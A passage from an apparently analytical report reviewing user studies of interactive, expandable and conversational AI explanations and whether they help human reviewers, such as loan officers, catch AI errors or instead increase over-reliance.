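Quiz scores and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly among the groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected random weights to produce the best understanding and the highest satisfaction, because people would see varied counterfactuals without having to operate the sliders. The results were in line with their other prediction, that user control would be the most demanding. People with sliders reported significantly more frustration than either other group, and more mental demand than the group with fixed weights.

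The group with sliders was also the most active. They selected cases and requested sets of counterfactuals about twice as often in total as the group with fixed weights, but learned no more. They excluded features 33% of the time, compared with 14% when the system chose at random. Kölmel and colleagues think the participants were using the controls to simplify the task.

This is only weak evidence against user control. The group with user control averaged 0.3 points lower on the quiz than the group with fixed weights. With 21 or 22 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.2. Scores were also high in every group, perhaps because the model had so few features, and that left little room for sliders to help.

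The three groups also didn't see exactly the same content. The group with fixed weights never saw counterfactuals with a feature excluded, which might have revealed something new. That would have favoured the other two groups, but they still did no better. A bigger limitation here is that no group had a static report. All three groups chose their own cases and pressed a button for more, so the experiment compares an explanation with a few controls to one with many.

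People with fixed weights felt they understood the algorithm best, although they scored about the same as everyone else. The researchers suggest this may be an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. But their self-rating was only 4.27 out of 7, just above the midpoint. The sliders may also have made people underestimate what they had learned, since struggling with a tool can feel like failing to understand.

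### The same text behind a click

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) came closer to testing an expandable report. The explanations described an AI system's training data, including how it was collected, what it contained and what it was meant to be used for. The four versions were a summary and a detailed explanation, each with and without progressive disclosure. At each level of detail, the text was the same whether or not readers had to open it.

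The 32 participants used the explanations to assess AI systems. They filled in questionnaires about their trust, understanding, learning, cognitive load and the system's perceived fairness. They also gave interviews and named the system's advantages and disadvantages, so the researchers could judge how accurate their critiques were.

Detailed explanations raised trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them even though they increased cognitive load. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that load, but it made participants feel that they had learned more.

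This is a disappointing result for progressive disclosure, whose main purpose is to make detail easier to handle. But the load may have been too low to test this well. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports an average load of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for the detailed explanations, which it calls moderate. Hiding text may help more when there is enough of it to overwhelm people, as there might be in a sixty-line loan report.

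Like other ratings, participants' feeling of having learned more is weak evidence of a benefit. Their critiques could have provided a firmer measure, but Anik and Bunt found them hard to score because participants drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants could also list plausible strengths and weaknesses without deep understanding, and the task had no known error for them to catch.

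Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more favourable account, reporting that detailed explanations with progressive disclosure led to the best critiques, with a cognitive load similar to that of the summaries. The abstract of the published paper says that progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load. The page also reports that users preferred the summaries, whereas the paper reports that they preferred the detailed versions. The paper is the better source because it has been reviewed and is consistent with the workshop paper. The page's account shouldn't count as evidence for expandable explanations unless the underlying data support it.

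The two accounts also seem inconsistent about the study's design. According to the project page, each participant saw only one version, which would mean about eight people per version. It is hard to see how participants could prefer one level of detail to the other if they had seen only one.

Participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. Anik and Bunt suspect that participants sometimes focused on whatever supported their first impression. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful, which the researchers treat as a drawback because too little detail can prevent people from reasoning critically about a system. But some doubt could be useful to a loan officer if it led them to check the bank statement.

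In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Anik and Bunt gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system, either as a narrative or as questions and answers. The format changed what participants emphasised in their critiques and how accurate the critiques were. Anik's page on the study, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, adds that people with the question-and-answer format investigated only what they already suspected. This needs confirmation, given the discrepancies on the other project page, but the officer with the January extract would face the same risk.

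### Finding the wrong step

The best result for interactive explanations comes from a task much closer to review. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates to check four- to seven-step solutions to school maths problems. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, named the step where it went wrong. The analysis covers 125 people, each of whom checked ten solutions in one of four formats.

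The control group read plain text. Another group saw the same steps in highlighted text, one at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. A third saw them as lines of simple code, and a fourth as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
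| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly. People also tended to work faster with the interactive formats, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

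The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging the solutions, locating the errors and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The evidence for the interactive formats therefore comes from the separate comparisons with plain text, which have their own results. For judging the solutions, these range from p = 0.003 for the diagram to p = 0.047 for the interactive text, so the evidence for the diagram is much stronger.

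Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected them all without reading them would have judged 90% correctly, more than any of the four groups did. A format that only made people more suspicious would therefore have seemed to help. Locating the error is a better test because a suspicious person still has to find the right step. The gap between formats was wider on this test. The share of errors that participants located was 19 percentage points higher with the diagram than with plain text.

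The experiment provides little evidence about under-reliance, because each participant saw only one correct solution, which gives roughly 31 judgments of correct solutions per format. If a bank's officers reviewed 100 AI decisions, ten of them wrong, a gain of 19 percentage points would mean catching about two more errors. If the same format led them to reject an extra 3% of the 90 correct decisions, they would wrongly reject about three more. Zhou and colleagues understandably limited the session to ten solutions to avoid tiring people, and they wanted one example of each of nine types of error. But this left little data on how often people reject correct decisions, the mistake that matters most when an AI is usually right.

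The interactive formats also changed several things at once. All three put the problem and the solution side by side, added a short summary of the problem's figures, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. A static report could include all of these features. The summary repeated facts from the problem, so people who read the plain text had the same information but had to find it themselves.

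The interactive text and diagram showed one step at a time. The code format had playback controls but didn't hide later steps, and people using it did about as well as people using the interactive text. Hiding later steps may therefore have contributed little, and the layout and colours may account for most of the benefit. Participants' opinions are inconclusive. The proportion who were neutral or positive about showing one step at a time was 97% for the diagram, 82% for the text and 57% for the code, but at least 85% of the diagram group were also neutral or positive about every other feature.

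### Why the results differ

These experiments gave people different tasks. Kölmel and colleagues asked participants to learn how a model worked, and Anik and Bunt asked for an overall assessment of a system. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to find a particular mistake in an answer, which is what a reviewer does. A format can make a mistake easier to find without helping people understand the model better.

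Zhou's participants also got more structure. The diagram showed which figures fed into each step, so people could check a step without searching through a paragraph, and the "next" button only required them to decide whether to continue. Kölmel's participants got more control, but with five sliders, a user has to decide what to test, choose the settings and work out which of them caused the result. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that such controls are useful mainly to people who already have a hypothesis. This fits the maze experiments described earlier, in which people relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made the advice easy to check.

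In the expandable design for the refused loan, the side-by-side documents provide structure, and the box for corrected figures provides control. The officer needs the comparison first, because they have no reason to recalculate anything until they suspect the debt figure is wrong.

The maths task favoured the interactive formats because everything needed to find the error was on the screen, whereas an officer may have to look in another document. Participants could also have solved the problems themselves. An AI agent's trace can be far longer than the task's seven steps, so the diagram might become unreadable.

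Anik and Bunt didn't directly measure how many errors people caught, so they might have missed a real benefit. Progressive disclosure could have helped people spot a flaw in the data, even though they found it no less tiring, or it could have made them miss one. The higher ratings for perceived learning are compatible with either.

Finally, all three experiments were small. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each. The difference would therefore have to be at least about 0.87 standard deviations with 21 people per group, as in Kölmel's experiment, and 0.72 with 31, as in Zhou's. With Anik and Bunt's 32 participants split into halves, it would have to be at least about one standard deviation, although having each person see several versions would make smaller differences detectable.

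By comparison, Haag's meta-analysis found that adding any explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take almost 2,000 people per group, so the two smaller experiments' failure to find a significant benefit is weak evidence that no benefit exists. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only large estimates reach statistical significance. The true advantage of Zhou's formats is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

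Liu's experiment is more informative because it had 216 people per group in each task, enough to detect a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. It found no improvement in decisions with the interactive version, even though that version contained extra information.

### An experiment on expandability alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting a reviewer open detail on demand. An experiment that did would use the same text, headings, colours and order in every version, and change only what is visible at the start. For loan officers, it could compare four versions:

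| Version | Visible at the start | What the officer can open |
|---|---|---|
| Static report | First layer and all further detail | Nothing more |
| Expandable report | First layer | Any further detail |
| Matched report | First layer and whatever a paired officer opened on the same case | Nothing more |
| Summary | First layer | Nothing |

Comparing the static and expandable reports shows the effect of hiding detail until someone asks for it. The matched report separates the effect of choosing what to read from the effect of reading less. If officers did as well with the matched report as with the expandable one, choosing would have added nothing. Comparing the summary with the other reports shows whether the further detail is useful.

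The static and expandable reports contain the same facts, but officers with the expandable report will read less. The experimenters shouldn't try to equalise how much officers read, because that difference is part of the effect under study.

The result would probably depend on where the errors appear. If the first layer always showed the error, all four versions would do about equally well. The cases should therefore include some errors that appear in the first layer and others that appear only in the further detail, while the verdict looks reasonable. Officers might catch more of these hidden errors with the static report, because they can come across them by accident, or fewer, if they stop reading carefully when faced with sixty lines.

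Most of the AI's decisions should be right, as they would be at a bank. Each officer could review 40 applications, eight of which the AI had decided wrongly. The experimenters would record how many wrong decisions the officer accepts, how many right ones they reject, whether they can name the faulty figure, and how long each case takes. If officers didn't have to name the faulty figure, blanket suspicion could be mistaken for skill, as it was in the maths experiment.

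Each version would need about 400 judgments of wrong decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught. If every judgment were independent, 50 officers making eight judgments each would be enough. But some officers are more careful than others, so each officer's judgments will tend to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, each version would need about 84 officers, or about 340 in all. That is more than five times as many people as Kölmel and colleagues tested, and loan officers are harder to recruit than students.

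The expandable report could be worth using even if officers caught fewer errors with it. In the earlier calculation for ordinary cases, officers spent eight minutes reading the full report and caught 60% of errors, which was worth €20 a case to the bank. If they spent three minutes on an expandable report and caught 50%, it would be worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 2,000 − 5 × 3 = €35 a case. The bank would gain, but more applicants would be wrongly refused. The experimenters should therefore report errors and time separately, so that a saving in time doesn't hide a rise in missed errors.

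## Does asking the AI questions make reviewers more critical or more trusting?

An expandable report covers only the questions its designer thought of. In the design for the refused loan, an officer can open five questions, and none of them is "Does this applicant still have the car loan?" An officer who could talk to the system could ask that in their own words, follow up on the answer, and skip whatever they already knew. In experiments so far, conversation has helped people look up simple facts faster, but it hasn't clearly helped them notice when a model is wrong. In one experiment on loan decisions, people who could question the AI gave up more of their own correct answers.

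### Looking up facts

MYCIN had trouble with ambiguous questions and follow-ups. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a language model. TalkToModel translates a question into a command, runs the command on the model it is explaining, and puts the result into a prewritten template. If a user asks "What if they were twenty years older?", it takes "they" to mean the group of people the user last asked about. Its commands could express 30 of 31 typical questions from the question bank by Liao and colleagues.

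Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. They asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool. The healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if the questions they gave up on are counted as wrong. The median answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

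These questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to one prediction, had answers that people could look up. Nobody had to decide whether a prediction was right. One of the machine learning specialists said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves than get an answer within seconds.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage of chat remains on harder tasks. In the study, 134 industrial managers completed three tasks about a simulated factory. Some used a dashboard, and the others used a chatbot based on GPT-4o with access to the same data. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The later tasks required managers to combine more pieces of information.

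| Task | Accuracy: chat | Accuracy: dashboard | Seconds: chat | Seconds: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 | 339 |

Across the three tasks, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the two tools. The chatbot's lead on both measures shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest. Managers found the chatbot less demanding overall, but that advantage also fell by more than half. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so managers getting used to the dashboard may explain part of the change. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with harder tasks because it keeps several figures in view, whereas a chat user has to remember earlier answers or go back to them.

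A chat might therefore suit an officer who wants to know the date of the debt figure. The officer could probably compare the register extract with the bank statement better by seeing both on the screen.

### Five ways to explain a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, each described by eleven features such as income and loan amount. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right in seven of the ten cases.

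One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation on separate tabs, including a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a tool for changing the inputs. A third group got the same explanations through a scripted chat, choosing questions from buttons and menus. A fourth group used a version of the chat that steered them towards the three features they had said mattered most to their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which selected from the same five explanations and reworded the results.

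| Average | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all five averages were below the 70% that people would have scored by accepting every verdict. The language-model chat added 40 minutes to the study compared with the verdict alone. Some of that time was spent learning to use the chat and answering extra questionnaires, so the chat added an average of less than four minutes to each of the ten cases, or less than €20 per case at the loan officer's rate of €5 a minute.

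Self-reliance, the measure on which the groups differed most, covers only the cases in which a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same measure, gives a formula that amounts to:

right answers kept ÷ (right answers kept + right answers given up for the AI's wrong one)

Suppose an officer reviews ten applications this way, and the AI is wrong about three of them. The officer's first answer is right on two of those three. They keep one of those right answers and switch to the AI's answer on the other, so their self-reliance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The third case doesn't count, because the officer and the AI make the same mistake.

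In the experiment, when people were right and the AI disagreed, those who saw only the AI's verdict kept their answer more than half the time, while those who had the language-model chat kept it about one time in nine. The two groups were still about equally accurate, because people with explanations also tended to correct more of their own mistakes.

Each person's score rests on at most three cases, so individual scores varied widely. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. That group's self-reliance was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but the later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones. The evidence is stronger for the fall from 0.57 with the verdict alone to 0.29 with the dashboard, because it comes from the main experiment.

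That decline is a problem for expandable explanations generally, since the dashboard also showed explanations on demand. But no group saw a static report, so the experiment can't separate the effect of opening explanations on demand from the effect of having explanations at all. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding a fixed paragraph of explanation also made people agree with more wrong answers.

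Participants could check the AI's verdict only against the eleven features. Asking questions could give them more detail about the AI's reasons, but not new evidence such as a bank statement. A chatbot that could search the applicant's file might work better, and a current language model might point out the old register extract without being asked.

People would still have to ask the chatbot something useful. The 61 people with the language-model chat sent 1,946 messages, or about three per case. Around 40% were based on the five questions the system suggested. Others were greetings or asked for the chatbot's opinion, such as whether the application was creditworthy. An answer to that question comes from the system the person is supposed to be checking, even though it might feel like a second opinion.

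### Better understanding, according to the abstract

The tests in the same paper provide little support for the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can give people a better understanding of the AI, and more trust in it, than the dashboard does. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats, and He and colleagues report no support for their hypothesis about it. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats either, but they count their hypothesis about trust as partly supported because people with the scripted chats rated the AI as slightly more understandable and predictable.

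The experiment also included an objective measure of understanding, and the language-model group scored significantly worse on it than the other three groups with explanations. The measure compared the features people said had most influenced their own decisions with the features that had most influenced the AI. A low score could mean that someone misunderstood the AI, or that they understood it but gave more weight to something else. Across the experiment, people with higher scores made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but had lower self-reliance (−0.30). The AI was right most of the time, and reasoning as it does helps in those cases.

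### Chat compared with written answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared letting people question a chatbot with giving them a fixed set of written answers. They asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Half the participants could ask a language model about the plots. The others had written questions and answers, based on questions people asked in a pretest and on the topics the chat was meant to cover.

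After 16 practice cases, participants lost access to this help, then made predictions for new cases and answered questions about the conditions in which the model made large errors. The chat group answered 34% of those questions correctly and the group with written answers 31%, where guessing would score 17%. The chat group's predictions were off by 101 bikes on average and the other group's by 98, compared with 121 for the model. None of the differences between the two groups was significant.

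Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, because the differences they observed were small. That seems too confident. With 42 people, the true effect of chat on spotting the model's errors could plausibly range from 7 percentage points worse to 13 better. Participants also made only modest use of the help. The test measured what they remembered, whereas a loan officer could ask questions while deciding.

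Other studies of conversation have had mixed results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites some research in which conversation led to more appropriate reliance on the AI than static explanations did, and other research in which it led to over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

### Why a conversation might be reassuring

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, as Kölmel and colleagues did in their slider experiment. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) provided the classic demonstration. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and answered a question that tested their knowledge. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than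 their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found something similar with explanations of AI. In two studies with 147 people in total, non-technical users worked with feature attributions in a spreadsheet-like display. They felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

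Chatting with an AI could strengthen reviewers' illusion of understanding because the AI can answer almost any question. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. They may also mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they consider its source an authority.

The loan experiment is only indirect evidence of this illusion of understanding. People who found the explanations more useful had lower self-reliance (a correlation of −0.30), as we would expect if the illusion were real. But people who already agreed with the AI might also have rated its explanations highly. A bank could test for the illusion directly by asking officers to rate their understanding of a refusal, write down how the system reached it and where each figure came from, and then rate their understanding again.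 If chat strengthens the illusion, ratings should fall more among officers who used a chat than among those who used a dashboard.

Fluency is another possible cause. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), explanations that people found easy to understand conveyed more but also misled people more. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 works and describes a "fluency trap", in which trust rises but decisions don't improve. Its main evidence about conversational explanations is the loan experiment, so it adds little independent support. Fluency is also hard to separate from length, because longer explanations raise confidence by themselves.

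People with the language-model chat reported slightly less trust in the AI than people with the dashboard or the scripted chats, although the difference was not significant. If fluency worked by raising trust, they should have reported the most. They gave up their right answers without reporting more trust, so a bank that surveyed its officers about trust might not notice the problem.

A chatbot may also persuade people because it seems human. Two studies by overlapping teams examine dialogue with an AI in tasks where people try to detect deception. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, expect dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, are more wary. They propose that a system that explains itself in dialogue may seem more human, which affects whether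 people think it is trying to help or persuade them, and so how much they rely on it. They tested this with 100 people and hotel reviews. Neither abstract reports a result, so for now these are hypotheses.

People's opinion of an adviser doesn't always affect what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

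### Evidence for and against

One objection to these results is that the conversations were badly designed, because the AI always gave a verdict first and then explained it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this "recommend and defend". In 2023, Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which makes no recommendation. It might show a doctor that diseases A and C are the most likely, then offer evidence for and against each. The doctor chooses what to look at and makes the decision.

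Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 characteristics, such as age and education, for each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. Some also got an AI's estimate, its evidence for and against a high income, or both. In the evaluative version, participants saw no estimate but could open the evidence with two buttons.

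Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Someone who estimates an 80% chance that a person earns more than the median scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if not. Lower scores are better, and always estimating 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| What participants had | Brier score | Seconds per case |
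|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative version had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Two groups had the same kind of evidence, one with it visible from the start and the other with it behind buttons, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of making evidence expandable. The group with visible evidence scored better on average, so hiding it may have done some harm. Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened the evidence in every round.

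Kornowicz describes an earlier test with better results, in which Le and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. People made better decisions, and took no more time, when they saw evidence about each option without a recommendation. The results might differ because Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, or because their task involved fewer features. Kornowicz also cites a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made better decisions, and learned more, when they got an explanation without a recommendation.

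The steered chat in the loan experiment was another attempt at evaluative AI. It encouraged people to compare their reasons with the AI's, but its effects on trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary scripted chat. Because participants still saw the AI's verdict, the experiment tested a milder idea than Miller's. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments about exam questions, which also came with an answer, looked more promising, but that difference could have been due to chance.

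Evaluative AI does not easily suit a loan officer, who has to confirm or overturn an existing refusal. The bank could hide the refusal until the officer had formed a view. Even then, evidence drawn only from the model's inputs would include debts of €13,000 as a reason to refuse but omit the bank statement.

A chat could supply the evidence against the refusal if the bank limited what the language model could write. As in TalkToModel, the language model could interpret the officer's question while a fixed template reported the result. An officer who asked what counted against the refusal would then get the register entry and the final car loan payment, each with its date and a link to the document. This would leave less room for a persuasive argument, though the officer would still have to ask.

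## Do reviewers open what they need, or should the system choose?

Reviewers have to know what to ask a chatbot or which line to open in an expandable report. People often seem to leave optional detail closed, but few studies have counted what professional reviewers open. It is even harder to find out whether they open the detail when the AI's decision is wrong. The system could choose the detail for them, but its mistakes would then also affect what they see.

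### Readers who stop at the first layer

Expert systems such as MYCIN gave explanations when the user typed a command. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the research on explanations in such systems and concluded that they matter to people who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to solve a problem. Well-designed explanations improved performance and learning, but people apparently didn't use them if getting them took too much effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where this would be fairly unobtrusive, and providing links otherwise.

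A loan officer looking at an ordinary debt figure has none of these reasons to open an explanation.

Layered privacy notices, which link a one-screen overview to the full policy, give some idea of whether people open the detail they need. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009), 749 internet users answered questions about a company's policy. Each read either the full text, a layered notice or a standardised report called Privacy Finder.

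The hardest question was whether the company could use readers' phone numbers for telemarketing. Readers of layered notices, which showed an overview with the full text one click away, answered correctly 28% of the time, compared with 39% for readers of the full text and 33% for guessing. McDonald and colleagues inferred from the lower score that few people had gone past the overview, but they had no click logs to confirm this.

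The comparison is also less clear than it looks, because the study included layered notices for only three of the six companies. Two of the notices were the companies' own, and the researchers had created the third for an earlier study. For those three companies, readers of the full text were right about 35% of the time. The remaining gap of about seven percentage points could be due to chance.

The layered format worked well for a question about opting out of marketing emails when the answer was on the first screen. The researchers' own overview included the opt-out text, and 92% of its readers answered correctly, about the same as with that company's full policy. One of the companies' own overviews offered only a link labelled "Web form", and 18% of its readers answered correctly, compared with 33% for the full policy. Readers rated layered notices slightly easier to understand than the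 other formats, although they answered less accurately.

Privacy Finder normally shows the main points and lets readers expand the rest. In earlier tests, people rarely expanded it, so the researchers put everything on one page for this experiment. 61% of readers of that version answered the telemarketing question correctly. Part of the improvement probably came from the content, since Privacy Finder makes companies state whether they telemarket.

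### What professionals open

These readers were volunteers hoping to win a gift card, and a loan officer has more reason to be careful. The clearest counts of how often professionals open such information don't involve AI. *Implementing an mHealth system for substance use disorders in primary care* describes a clinic where staff could log in to a report on patients using a mobile health system. Over 11 months, five of the 17 clinicians never opened the report. Nine logged in on fewer than four days on average, and the other three on about 72. One of those three was responsible for checking the report, and the other two were on the research team.

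The clinic eventually had a few clinicians check the report once or twice a week and tell their colleagues what mattered. Two clinicians also set up email alerts for relapses. With these arrangements, the other clinicians no longer had to remember to check the report.

In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians summarised complex patient cases using a tool with links to the underlying clinical notes. They opened 252 links in 87 chart reviews, or about three per review. The average was 5.8 for one case, 2.0 for another and 0.9 for the third. So professionals do vary how much they open from case to case, and an expandable report depends on that. But the counts don't show whether the physicians opened the right notes, or whether they missed anything in the case where they opened fewest.

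A hospital warning system called CONCERN comes closer to an expandable explanation of an AI decision. It predicts which patients will deteriorate and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, which staff can double-click to see details of the prediction. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital units with and without the system across 60,893 hospital stays. Patients whose care teams had the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death.

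This result is impressive, but the trial didn't test the icon without the details, so the icon alone might have produced the whole benefit. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* used the hospitals' log files and found that staff opened the details at similar rates for patients of different sexes, races, ethnicities and primary languages, which is reassuring about fairness. To learn whether the details help people catch mistakes, researchers would also have to compare how often staff open them for right and wrong predictions.

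The 14 clinical experts interviewed for *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts* valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar situations. They were not very concerned if different methods explained the same alert differently, provided the alert was accurate. That is sensible for someone who wants to act on an alert, but a reviewer doesn't yet know whether the alert is accurate, and conflicting explanations might be a reason to check.

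### Why the right item stays closed

To catch an error in a hidden layer, an officer has to suspect that something is wrong, open the right item, and recognise the error. Suppose the chance of suspecting is 30%, the chance of then opening the right item is 50%, and the chance of then recognising the error is 80%. The officer catches:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12% of hidden errors

If the bank made the hidden layer so clear that officers who opened it always recognised the error, they would still catch it only 15% of the time. Doubling the chance that officers become suspicious would instead raise the figure to 24%. Improving the deeper layers therefore achieves little if officers have no reason to open them.

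People seem less likely to look at explanations when they agree with the AI, as Springer's interviews with university advisors suggested. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) had included agreement among the factors that might affect whether people seek explanations.

An officer may also open only the explanations that fit a first impression, as Anik and Bunt suspected their participants of doing. Someone who already thinks the applicant has too much debt might open only "Why is the score 41?" and be reassured by the correct sum. The bank's log would record that the officer opened an explanation and spent time on it, so if the bank judged officers by how often they opened explanations, it would count this as careful work.

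Finally, an officer may suspect an error and know where to look but have forty applications waiting. Optional reading is the easiest thing to drop, since nobody will notice a closed panel. This officer leaves the same record in the log as one who suspected nothing, but needs more time rather than a warning. The bank could get some idea of which problem it has by comparing how often officers open the panel on quiet and busy days.

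### Making people think first

One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means making it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In the best-known test with AI advice, a 2021 nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some designs made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

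Progressive disclosure, such as an expandable report, shows the AI's answer and hides the reasons, so reviewers can accept the answer without thinking first. The design in which people clicked to see the suggestion was different because it hid the answer itself.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. The study assigned 18 of its 108 participants to each kind of support and gave everyone 20 questions. On each question, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then got their assigned support. The table gives p-values for changes in how engaged people were and how often they were right. Values below 0.05 are usually considered statistically significant.

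| Support | What it added | Engagement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | The AI's reasoning in words | 0.049 | Unclear |
| Visual explanation | A display of what the AI had focused on | 0.776 | Unclear |
| Confidence levels | The AI's confidence and the participant's own | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Human feedback | A prompt for participants to enter their own confidence | 0.006 | 0.674 |
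| AI-driven questions | Questions about the AI's suggestion | 0.058 | 0.302 |
| Performance visualisation | The AI's and the participant's results over time | 0.009 | 0.092 |

Two accuracy results are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports that text explanations improved accuracy, but the results section reports that visual ones did. The abstract also lists performance visualisation as a significant improvement, although its p-value is 0.092. The paper consistently reports a significant gain in accuracy for only one kind of support, confidence levels.

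Prompting people to enter their own confidence made them more engaged but did not significantly improve their decisions, so engagement is a doubtful substitute for measuring accuracy. With only 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The p-values also compare each group with its own earlier answers, so they don't establish that one kind of support works better than another.

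Everyone in this experiment had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time (94 of 203 decisions). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time (200 of 481). Deciding first did not make them good at telling which suggestions to follow. It might still have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the suggestion straight away.

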